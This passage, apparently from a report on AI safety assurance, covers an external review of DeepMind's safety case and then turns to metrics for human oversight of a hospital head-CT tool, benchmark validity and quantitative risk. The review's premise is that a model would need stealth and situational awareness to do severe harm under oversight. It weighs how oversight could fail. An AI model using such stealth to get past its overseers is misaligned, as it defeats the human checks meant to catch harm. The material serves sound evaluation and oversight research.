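- Tests showed that the model lacked sufficient ability in these areas.

If a model needs both abilities and lacks either one, the conclusion follows, so the reviewers concentrated on the premises and on what the conclusion covered.

Six reviewers worked about one day a week for three months, using Assurance 2.0. Each first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to check its scope, model the system, work out for themselves how severe harm could occur, weigh the evidence and write counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson.

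In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) begin any assessment by asking what the system is and how good it has to be. The DeepMind case did not settle either question. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

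The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on the same task, so together they provided less evidence than eleven independent tests would. A model might also fail them because it was bad at using tools. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave no numbers because the tests overlapped and any probabilities would have been highly subjective.

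In one counter-case, the reviewers challenged DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do it. The reviewers cited two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike accident is enough to refute the premise as a general rule, but it is weak evidence about how often oversight fails or about oversight at Google.

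The counter-case also includes an objection to the comparison with employees. A model can work faster than a person and produce more than anyone can review, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. Companies save money by checking less. Reviewers get tired, face deadlines and come to trust a system that is usually right. Above all, the case left out who would review what, how quickly they could step in and who could shut the model down. It has the same weakness as the hospital's G-3 before anyone fills in EV-3, because a claim that people will catch the errors gives little assurance until someone describes and measures their work.

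The reviewers' other main objection is that DeepMind relied on product assurance alone. They argue that a company also needs assurance of its processes and organisation, as is normal in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices.

| Kind of assurance | What the evidence is about | Example at the hospital | Missing from DeepMind's published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The system and how it behaves | Accuracy on local scans | Evidence other than behavioural tests |
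| Process | How people build, test and change it | Records of a new test after every update | Proof that results still hold for later versions, and that the testing software is sound |
| Organisational | The competence, authority and culture of those responsible | A manager who can switch the tool off without asking the finance director | Named people with power to veto a release, and evidence of staff competence |

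These kinds of evidence support one another. A good test result is weak evidence about next month's model unless someone controls updates, and a rule about updates is little use if people can override it to meet a sales deadline.

The review also has limits. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement, so the company may have evidence that is missing from the publication. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't establish that DeepMind had used it for one. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, so the team's favourable opinion of the method isn't fully independent.

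Review time is another problem. DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. A three-month review would use up most of that period, even if it began on the first day. The reviewers suggest that a closer exchange could be quicker, because they could have sent the case back as soon as they saw that it lacked a description of the system.

### Persuasion, paperwork and thin evidence

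A developer that writes its own safety case usually wants to release the product. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk, from the start of development. This answers part of the objection, since starting early gives a team time to act on bad news, but the team can still leave that news out of the safety case. Outsiders with access to the system and the authority to demand missing evidence are a better protection against such omissions.

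Some AI researchers have proposed that regulators should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful, because engineers devised risk cases to replace safety cases and authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. The DeepMind review provides some evidence for the proposal. Its counter-cases were more modest than a risk case, since they were meant to show only that the argument failed and not that harm would follow, but they exposed assumptions that the original authors had not challenged.

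More broadly, Feakins and colleagues think that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out most of the method. In a typical case, the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. They point out that engineers made aircraft safer through decisions at every stage of design, and that testing is only one step among many. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

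They propose building the case on a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what people have done about it. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the team first asks whether it can remove the dangerous material from the training data. If some remains, the team trains the model to refuse, then adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The usual British test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

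This is sound advice for a developer, but the last step works badly for the worst outcomes. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. If so, no expense is grossly disproportionate, and there is no point at which the owner can stop spending under the rule. The approach is also harder for a buyer. The hospital can keep a hazard log for its own department, but it didn't train the model, so the manufacturer would have to provide its part of the argument.

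Another group of AI researchers, Bowen and colleagues, took the Ministry of Defence's standards to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, since the ministry requires people to manage a system's safety until they retire it. They suspect that safety cases written only for release encouraged the mistake. Their own example of a safety case uses evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring, but takes it from published research on various systems. The example illustrates what a better case would contain, but nobody has yet applied it to an actual model.

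A diagram can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Feakins and colleagues found a published template in which evidence sits directly under a claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. GSN users can mark such a link and attach a separate argument about how much confidence it deserves. In the hospital's case, that argument would explain why 60 old scans, slipped into the queue during one month, are a fair test of what radiologists do all year. The notation lets reviewers show where an explanation is needed, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is sound.

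It is hard to say how much the structure helps. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, without robust evidence that they work, and that the approach can decay into bureaucracy, as it did before the Nimrod crash. The DeepMind review doesn't settle the matter, because nobody gave the same case to a similar team without the method. Its six readers already noticed many of the main problems on their first, unstructured reading, a week after studying the method, and the more experienced readers noticed more. A fairer trial would be to plant known flaws in several safety cases, give some reviewers the diagrams and others plain prose, and count how many flaws each group found.

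## How safety is turned into measurable properties

Every claim in a safety case eventually needs evidence, so someone has to decide what to measure. Waiting times are easy to measure because the hospital's image archive records when each scan arrived and when someone reported it. No archive records how alert a radiologist was or whether staff feel free to admit mistakes. For properties like these, people measure something else that they expect to vary with the property, and researchers disagree about how far that can work.

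### From a loss to a threshold

The hospital's claim G-3, that the radiologist will catch missed bleeds, might become a number like this:

| Step | Entry for the head-CT system |
|---|---|
| Loss | L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting disability from a treatable bleed. |
| Hazard | H-2: Doctors act as though a patient with a time-critical condition does not have one. |
| Safety constraint | SC-6: If the tool leaves a bleed unflagged, a radiologist must find and report it while treatment can still help. |
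| Property | The department's ability to recover from the tool's misses |
| Indicator | The share of unflagged bleeds that a radiologist reports within an hour of the scan |
| Threshold | At least 90% over three months. Below that, two people read every unflagged scan. |

Like SC-2, SC-6 has an if-then form. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses such constraints as a second level, to specify what the system must do if a hazard arises anyway. They are easier to measure than a simple prohibition because they include an event and a response, both of which can be counted.

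The indicator is narrower than the property. An hour stands in for "while treatment can still help", although some patients have less time. The 90% is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which can't be derived from data alone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, offer no universal thresholds for healthcare AI, because the right threshold depends on the baseline risk, the alternatives, the staffing and the capacity for follow-up care. They want each hospital to fix its thresholds in advance so that people can't move them to suit the result. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes how the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal turned off the refrigeration for a tank of toxic chemical, probably to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, and so lost its early warning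 of the 1984 disaster.

Real counts exist for part of the hospital's indicator. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tool with residents (doctors training in radiology) on 2,153 emergency head scans at Geneva University Hospitals. The residents read the scans without seeing the tool's output, and a senior radiologist's final report served as the correct answer. Of 331 bleeds, the tool missed 53 and the residents missed 12. The tool found six of the 12 bleeds the residents missed, and the residents found 47 of the 53 the tool missed, or 89%.

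With so few misses, the statistical margin runs from about 77% to 95%, so the result doesn't show whether these residents meet a 90% threshold. The residents found 96.4% of all bleeds, but reporting that figure instead of the 89% would have made them look better. The 89% may itself be too high, because a bleed that the tool, the resident and the senior radiologist all missed would not appear among the 331. Pedrini and colleagues also didn't report how long detection took, and because the residents never saw the flags, the study couldn't test whether they would be less careful when one was absent.

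A count of misses is also a poor measure of harm. In *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, ten of the eleven patients whose bleeds the tool missed were in grade 1 of a severity scale for head injuries. The eleventh, in grade 2, went home after four days without surgery. Two of the eleven died in hospital, one of a later stroke caused by a blocked artery and the other of a complication of COVID-19. A hospital that counted deaths after missed bleeds would have wrongly attributed both deaths to the tool.

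### Noticing an error and acting on it

Catching an AI error involves noticing it, noticing it soon enough and then doing something that works. Each has its own measure:

- Detection rate = AI errors that a person notices ÷ all AI errors
- Detection time = the time between the error and the moment someone notices it
- Success of intervention = errors that someone corrects in time ÷ errors that someone notices in time

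Suppose a department reviews 50 bleeds that its tool missed. Radiologists found 46 of them, 40 within an hour, and in 36 of those 40 the doctor on the ward got the message and acted on it in time. The detection rate is 92%, which would pass a 90% threshold. But only 80% were found within an hour, and success of intervention is 90%, so the whole chain worked in 36 of the 50 cases, or 72%. An average detection time would hide the worst delays, so the department should also report the longest ones.

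Gaube and colleagues list conditions that help explain a poor figure. To notice an error, people must have the right information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is available and practical at that moment. If radiologists find bleeds promptly but can't reach anyone on the ward, training them to read scans better won't help.

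A person who rejected everything the AI produced would detect every error, so the rate of false alarms matters too. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, which lets an analyst measure separately how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones and how willing they are to object.

### Measuring the team

To measure how well radiologists and a tool perform together, a hospital could give radiologists 1,000 old scans. For each scan, they say whether there is a bleed, see the tool's answer, and then give a final answer. The counts below are invented.

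| Invented counts | Tool right | Tool wrong | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Radiologist right at first | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Radiologist right at the end | 930 | 16 | 946 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 24 | 24 |

The main team measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Team accuracy − human accuracy | 94.6% − 92.0% = 2.6 points |
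| Synergy | Team accuracy − the higher of human and AI accuracy | 94.6% − 94.0% = 0.6 points |
| Following correct advice | Right final answers when the tool is right ÷ scans where the tool is right | 930 ÷ 940 = 98.9% |
| Overriding wrong advice | Right final answers when the tool is wrong ÷ scans where the tool is wrong | 16 ÷ 60 = 26.7% |
| Relative AI reliance | Changes from wrong to right ÷ scans where only the tool was right at first | 50 ÷ 60 = 83.3% |
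| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept ÷ scans where only the radiologist was right at first | 16 ÷ 40 = 40.0% |

The team is more accurate than either the radiologist or the tool alone. But on the 60 scans that the tool got wrong, the radiologists were wrong on 20 before they saw its answer and 44 afterwards, having changed 24 correct readings to wrong ones. Team accuracy doesn't reveal this because the tool is wrong on only 6% of scans. If the 24 are mostly thin bleeds of a kind that the tool often misses, the same kind of patient is harmed each time, even though average accuracy is higher.

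Signal detection theory separately measures how well radiologists distinguish wrong outputs from right ones and how reluctant they are to reject any output. If H is the share of wrong outputs they reject and F is the share of right outputs they reject, the first measure is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the second is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If we count the radiologists' initial answers as rejections when they differ from the tool's, d′ falls from 1.95 to 1.68 once they see the output, while c rises from 0.55 to 1.46. They become slightly worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones and much more reluctant to disagree. Sharper images would therefore probably help them less than a display that doesn't make an unflagged scan look clean.

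The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out that augmentation, the gain over people working alone, is useful to measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Anyone free to choose between a person, an AI and both needs to know about synergy, the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. To compare tasks with different units, they divide each difference by the standard deviation and correct for small samples, which gives Hedges' g. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found that augmentation was positive and synergy negative on average. Only 171 of their 1,955 comparisons with people working alone also included the AI working alone, so most of these experiments can't be used to tell whether the person added anything.

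### Two rates for reliance

Appropriate reliance has to be measured with two rates because people can improve on one while getting worse on the other. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. A combined score improved, but the researchers warn against concluding that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a sharper trade-off. People who saw example-based explanations were more likely to switch to correct advice than people who saw feature-based ones, but they kept fewer of their own right answers than people who got no explanation.

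Older measures can't show this. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, which is 97.4% in the invented test. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It is 74% in the same test, but it combines 50 helpful changes with 24 harmful ones.

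*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also combines the two rates into one ratio, relative AI reliance divided by (1 − relative self-reliance). The radiologists in the table score 1.39. A group that switched to correct advice only 50% of the time but kept 64% of its own right answers would get the same score. The ratio can't distinguish these groups, and the difference would matter to a hospital worried about missed bleeds.

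Researchers also disagree about what counts as reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten measured whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten used relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. The argument for excluding these cases is that a person who already agreed with the AI hasn't relied on it. The other two studies measured whether the AI's influence had been beneficial or harmful.

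Measuring the relative rates requires each person to answer before seeing the advice. In the hospital, a scan's place in the queue shows radiologists whether the tool flagged it, so the department could measure these rates only in a separate test. It would have to use the simpler rates during ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 studies tested mostly lay people, so their figures are a poor guide to what radiologists do.

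### Indicators for the organisation

The hospital also needs measures that cover the steps between a fault in the tool and an injured patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide this pathway into five stages and want an indicator, a responsible person and a planned response for each. Adapted to the hospital, it might look like this:

| Stage | Possible indicator | Responsible | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
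| Upstream weakness | Share of scans from scanners that were not in the training data | Manufacturer | Keep those scans away from the tool until someone has tested it on them |
| AI behaviour | Share of bleeds flagged, by scanner and software version | Manufacturer and hospital | Restrict the tool or restore the old version |
| Human response | Wrong outputs accepted, overrides, minutes spent checking | Head of department | Change the display or the division of work |
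| Effect on care | Longest waits for flagged and unflagged scans | Hospital management | Add staff or change the flagging threshold |
| Harm | Injuries and near misses per 1,000 scans | Safety officer | Stop using the tool and investigate |

The stages can give very different impressions of the same system. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised staff in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its recommendations actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. Yet in a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failed about as often with the model as without it, and the researchers attributed no serious adverse events to it. Those outcomes alone would not have revealed the bad advice, which on its own would have made the system look dangerous.

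Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that nobody has tested the scheme prospectively and that little evidence shows such governance reduces harm to patients. Several of its indicators are also ambiguous. In the invented test, radiologists disagreed with the tool on 26 scans, or 2.6%. An override rate this low could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and the correct answers are needed to tell which. Near-miss reports may rise because the work is more dangerous or because staff are more willing to report. Dividing by the number of scans corrects for a busy month but not for a change in staff's willingness to report.

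Workload is easier to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The first system therefore needed about a third more checking, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would not reveal.

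Leveson argues that an organisation should choose its indicators by asking what its safety depends on. She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. The hospital's safety case assumes that the manufacturer won't change the model unannounced, so the indicator is a change in the software's version number. For the assumption that radiologists read unflagged scans carefully, the indicator could be a fall in reading time. She asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail.

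Collecting many metrics doesn't ensure that any of them will help predict an accident. NASA's space shuttle programme was gathering 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. Hazard analysis can narrow down what to measure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that unsafe control actions can reveal missing feedback, which monitoring could then supply. At the hospital, UCA-5 occurred because the head of department couldn't see how long unflagged scans had waited.

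### Whether a measure captures what it should

Reading time is a convenient indicator of care, but a radiologist may read slowly because she is tired, or quickly because she is good. A measure has construct validity if it captures what people say it measures. Psychologists have two standard tests for this: convergent validity, which requires measures of the same thing to agree even when obtained by different methods, and discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to agree less. If reading time on unflagged scans measures care, it should rise and fall with the share of slipped-in bleeds that radiologists catch, and be less closely related to other things, such as the speed of the hospital's network.

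In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted these tests to AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in a similar order. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or because of formatting problems.

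Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many of the correlations were near zero or negative. A developer could therefore look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it chose. A shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which a language model graded free-form answers.

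Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

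The tests can also show that a benchmark measures what it was built to measure. Refusal benchmarks can't detect models that turn down harmless requests, so researchers built over-refusal benchmarks to find them. Models that did well on one kind of benchmark tended to do badly on the other, as intended.

Weak agreement doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues stress that a safety concept may have several parts that don't vary together, and that benchmark developers often define their concept too vaguely to tell whether it does. Strong agreement can also mislead, because the analysis doesn't remove the effect of general ability. A safety benchmark may correlate with reasoning only because stronger models do better at most things. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't seem specific to one generation.

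### From a benchmark score to exposure

Even a valid benchmark score doesn't measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only known risks and 79% rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels. The paper describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which a set of prompts stands in for safety and a score stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts.

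The ten recommendations begin with coverage. Benchmark developers should list the risks their benchmark leaves out, search for unforeseen failures and test for known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. They should relate failure rates to real use, justify any severity scale and add a safety margin for what the test can't cover. They should also define the harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record exact versions, draw test cases from real use and revise the benchmark with the people affected.

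Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But sexual requests were far more common in a collection of real conversations, so multiplying gives about 0.00001 per request for self-harm and 0.009 for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times. (The paper gives 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't match its inputs.) The result measures exposure, not harm, because one bad answer about self-harm may do much more damage than one about sexual content.

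A measure that accounts for exposure can also be wrong for some decisions. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. That estimate would help a regulator decide where to look first, but it would mislead a school choosing between the two models.

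### Trust, culture and legitimacy

The dispute is sharpest over properties that exist mainly in people's attitudes and relationships. Those who favour proxies reply that a rough measure is better than none, and that an organisation will neglect these properties if it measures only response times. Established questionnaires measure trust, and their scores have some connection with behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust scale were more likely to follow the AI's advice, with a correlation of 0.425. But trust scores explained only 18% of the variation, and people who follow advice may be following bad advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

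A questionnaire may also miss where the trust comes from. In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) observes that one person may trust an AI system because a trusted colleague does. If the colleague leaves, trust could fall even though the tool hasn't changed. Herrmann uses eight rules of thumb, such as whether people can see how a task is going and whether their effort brings them some benefit. He and his colleagues checked an earlier version against 306 problems from 13 workplaces, only one of which involved AI. An assessor using these rules makes a judgement and gives reasons that colleagues can dispute, but two departments can't easily compare results.

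Leveson's position on culture is between the two. She reports that decades of work on general indicators, some based on surveys of employees' attitudes, have brought little progress. But she insists that an organisation must find a way to measure whether people follow its safety policy, because a decline in culture can undermine every other safeguard. This is a reason to prefer specific observations to a general culture score. The hospital could check how often the head of department calls in a second radiologist when SC-4's alert sounds.

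The strongest objection to proxies is that people change their behaviour once a number affects them. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and Campbell's law, that using an indicator for social decisions tends to corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. If the hospital rewards radiologists for opening every scan within 40 minutes, they can open scans at 39 minutes and read them later. If it rewards them for overriding flags, they can override harmless ones. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it.

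A measure that people learn to game differs from a proxy that was wrong from the start. An American model, for example, used healthcare costs as a proxy for illness and so underestimated Black patients' needs. Validity tests could have exposed that proxy before anyone used it. They can't rule out gaming, because they usually rely on data collected before anyone had a reason to game the measure. Some measures are harder to game than others. If radiologists don't know which scans are tests, they can raise their catch rate only by reading all scans more carefully or by over-reporting bleeds, which shows up as more false alarms.

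Hospitals could settle part of the disagreement with an experiment. Several dozen departments using the same tool would first record culture scores, trust scores and override rates, with no consequences attached. If these proxies didn't predict how many planted bleeds the radiologists caught over the following year, or how long the longest waits were, they would have failed before anyone had a reason to game them. Half the departments, chosen at random, would then get a bonus for improving one of the proxies. If that proxy and the catch rate both rose in those departments, the sceptics would be wrong about that proxy. If only the proxy rose, staff would have learned to improve the measure without catching more bleeds.

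Legitimacy is harder to measure, because patients, radiologists and managers may disagree about what would make it acceptable to reorder the queue at all. Few complaints might mean that patients approve of the tool, or that nobody told them about it. When groups rate the same harm differently, an average score would hide the disagreement, which Yu and colleagues argue is information about whose values a measure reflects.

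## Whether the risk of the whole can be given a number

A hospital can have good figures for waiting times, missed bleeds and reliance and still not know how many patients the whole system is likely to harm next year. Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight combine such figures into an estimate of total risk, a practice called quantitative risk assessment. Critics object that nobody can know the probabilities used in the estimate.

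An estimate helps whenever someone has to choose. A regulator that sets a limit on risk needs an estimate to compare with it. A British rule lets a risk owner stop when further safety would cost grossly more than it is worth, and applying it requires some idea of how much the spending would reduce risk. A hospital that can afford either a second night radiologist or a second AI tool has to judge which would prevent more harm.

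*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) gives an example from the space shuttle. Engineers had used an older, unquantified method to list 313 failure scenarios for the shuttle's auxiliary power units, and had put 106 of them on a list of critical items. When analysts estimated probabilities, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the chance of losing the crew or the vehicle, and two of those 20 were not on the critical list. There were far too few accidents to check the 99% estimate. But the analysis was still useful because it found two overlooked scenarios, whatever their exact probability, and gave engineers a shorter list to work on.

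### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario s has a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to N

For the head-CT system, with invented numbers, the set might be:

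| Scenario | Chance in one year | Patients harmed | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms delay an unflagged bleed | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| The tool rejects all scans from a new scanner and nobody notices for a week | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| A faulty update makes the tool miss thin bleeds for a month | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
| Anything else | ? | ? | ? |

Kaplan and Garrick think the common definition of risk as probability times consequence is misleading, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor harm as equal. The delayed bleed and the faulty update both come to 0.5, but the hospital would deal with the first through its roster and with the second by ensuring that someone can switch the tool off quickly. Kaplan and Garrick would instead report the chance of each level of harm or worse. If no two of the listed scenarios happen in the same year, the chance of harm is 56% for at least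 one patient, 6% for at least four and 1% for fifty. Plotted, these figures make a "risk curve". Since the probabilities are uncertain too, a full account needs a family of such curves.

The last row is their answer to critics who say that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They agree, but want the analyst to give the missing scenarios a probability based on whatever evidence there is, which always includes the fact that no such scenario has happened yet.

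For a new system, a record of use without surprises is weak evidence. If a hospital has used an AI tool for a year without a surprise, a standard statistical rule lets it say with 95% confidence only that surprises happen less than about three times a year. Lowering that limit to once in a hundred years would take about 300 years of use without a surprise, either at one hospital or in total across many similar ones.

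### Estimating the chance of human error

Several of these likelihoods depend on what people do. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will get a given task wrong. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, trace its methods to the 1960s.

One of the simpler methods, SPAR-H, starts with a baseline error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for eight "performance shaping factors", such as stress and training. Suppose that a rested radiologist with a short queue overlooks 2% of bleeds on unflagged scans. If the analyst doubles this for tiredness and triples it for time pressure, the estimate for a busy night is 12%. (These numbers are invented too.)

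In THERP, an older and more laborious method, analysts break the task into steps and put them into a fault tree, a diagram of how errors combine to cause a failure. They also estimate conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone who has skipped one step will skip the next. Later methods are meant to model how people notice, interpret and decide, and in the newest, fatigue and workload can change during a simulated shift.

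The weak point is the source of the baselines and multipliers. According to Xiao and colleagues, the early methods relied heavily on expert judgment, which was inconsistent, and analysts did too little to validate them with simulator data. A shortage of good data still limits the field. Apostolakis considers the guidance adequate for routine work such as maintenance, but not for an accident in progress, especially when the crew makes it worse. The models also leave out the ingenuity crews often show in an emergency, so they can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

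The hospital would need one more multiplier for how a missing flag affects how carefully a radiologist looks, and it would have to measure this in its own department.

### When the person and the AI both miss

In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) uses a simple calculation to argue that an inaccurate AI can still make people safer. The paper responds to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose developers judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that a hazard goes undetected only if the researcher and the AI both miss it.

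Suppose the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their misses are independent, they both miss the same 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. Adding the AI therefore cuts undetected hazards from 20% to 6%, even though it misses more than the researcher does. For a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards, the same AI cuts undetected hazards from 50% to 15%.

All of Radpour's worked figures assume independence. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula. If the person misses a share a, the AI misses a share b, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

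P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the probability that both miss a hazard is 0.06 + 0.183r. At r = 0.3, this is 11.5%, nearly twice the 6% expected if their misses were independent. It can't exceed 20%, the person's own miss rate, so correlation by itself can cancel the benefit of the AI but can't make the two together miss more hazards than the person would alone.

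The person may make the system less safe by looking less carefully because the AI is there, or by dismissing its warnings because many have been false. Radpour acknowledges both problems but leaves them out of the calculation.

| Assumption | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% |
| Person and AI, independent misses | 6% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 11.5% |
| Person grows less careful and misses 35% | 10.5% |
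| Person dismisses a quarter of the AI's correct warnings | 9.5% |
| All three together | about 22% |

The 10.5% is 0.35 × 0.3. The AI catches 14 of the 20 percentage points that the person misses, but she ignores a quarter of those 14, which adds 3.5 points to the original 6 and gives the 9.5%. The AI is still well worth having after any one of the changes. If the person only became careless, she would have to miss two-thirds of all hazards before the AI stopped helping. But with all three changes together, more hazards get through than before the AI was introduced.

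The argument succeeds against the benchmark's developers, because a 70% score doesn't show that an AI is unsafe to use as a second check. The score doesn't show that the AI is safe for this use either, because the result depends on two facts about behaviour and one about correlation that testing the AI alone can't establish.

### How correlated are real errors?

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealised case in which neither the person nor the AI sees the other's output. The radiologists see the tool's output whenever they open the queue. Even when people and AI work separately, some cases are hard for both. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) treats independence as most plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are rare and more or less random.

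The Geneva comparison of an AI tool with trainee radiologists allows a rough check of whether their errors are independent. If they were, the tool and the trainees would both have missed about two of the 331 bleeds. They both missed six, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.18, but when both error rates are low, even a correlation that small can triple the number of joint misses.

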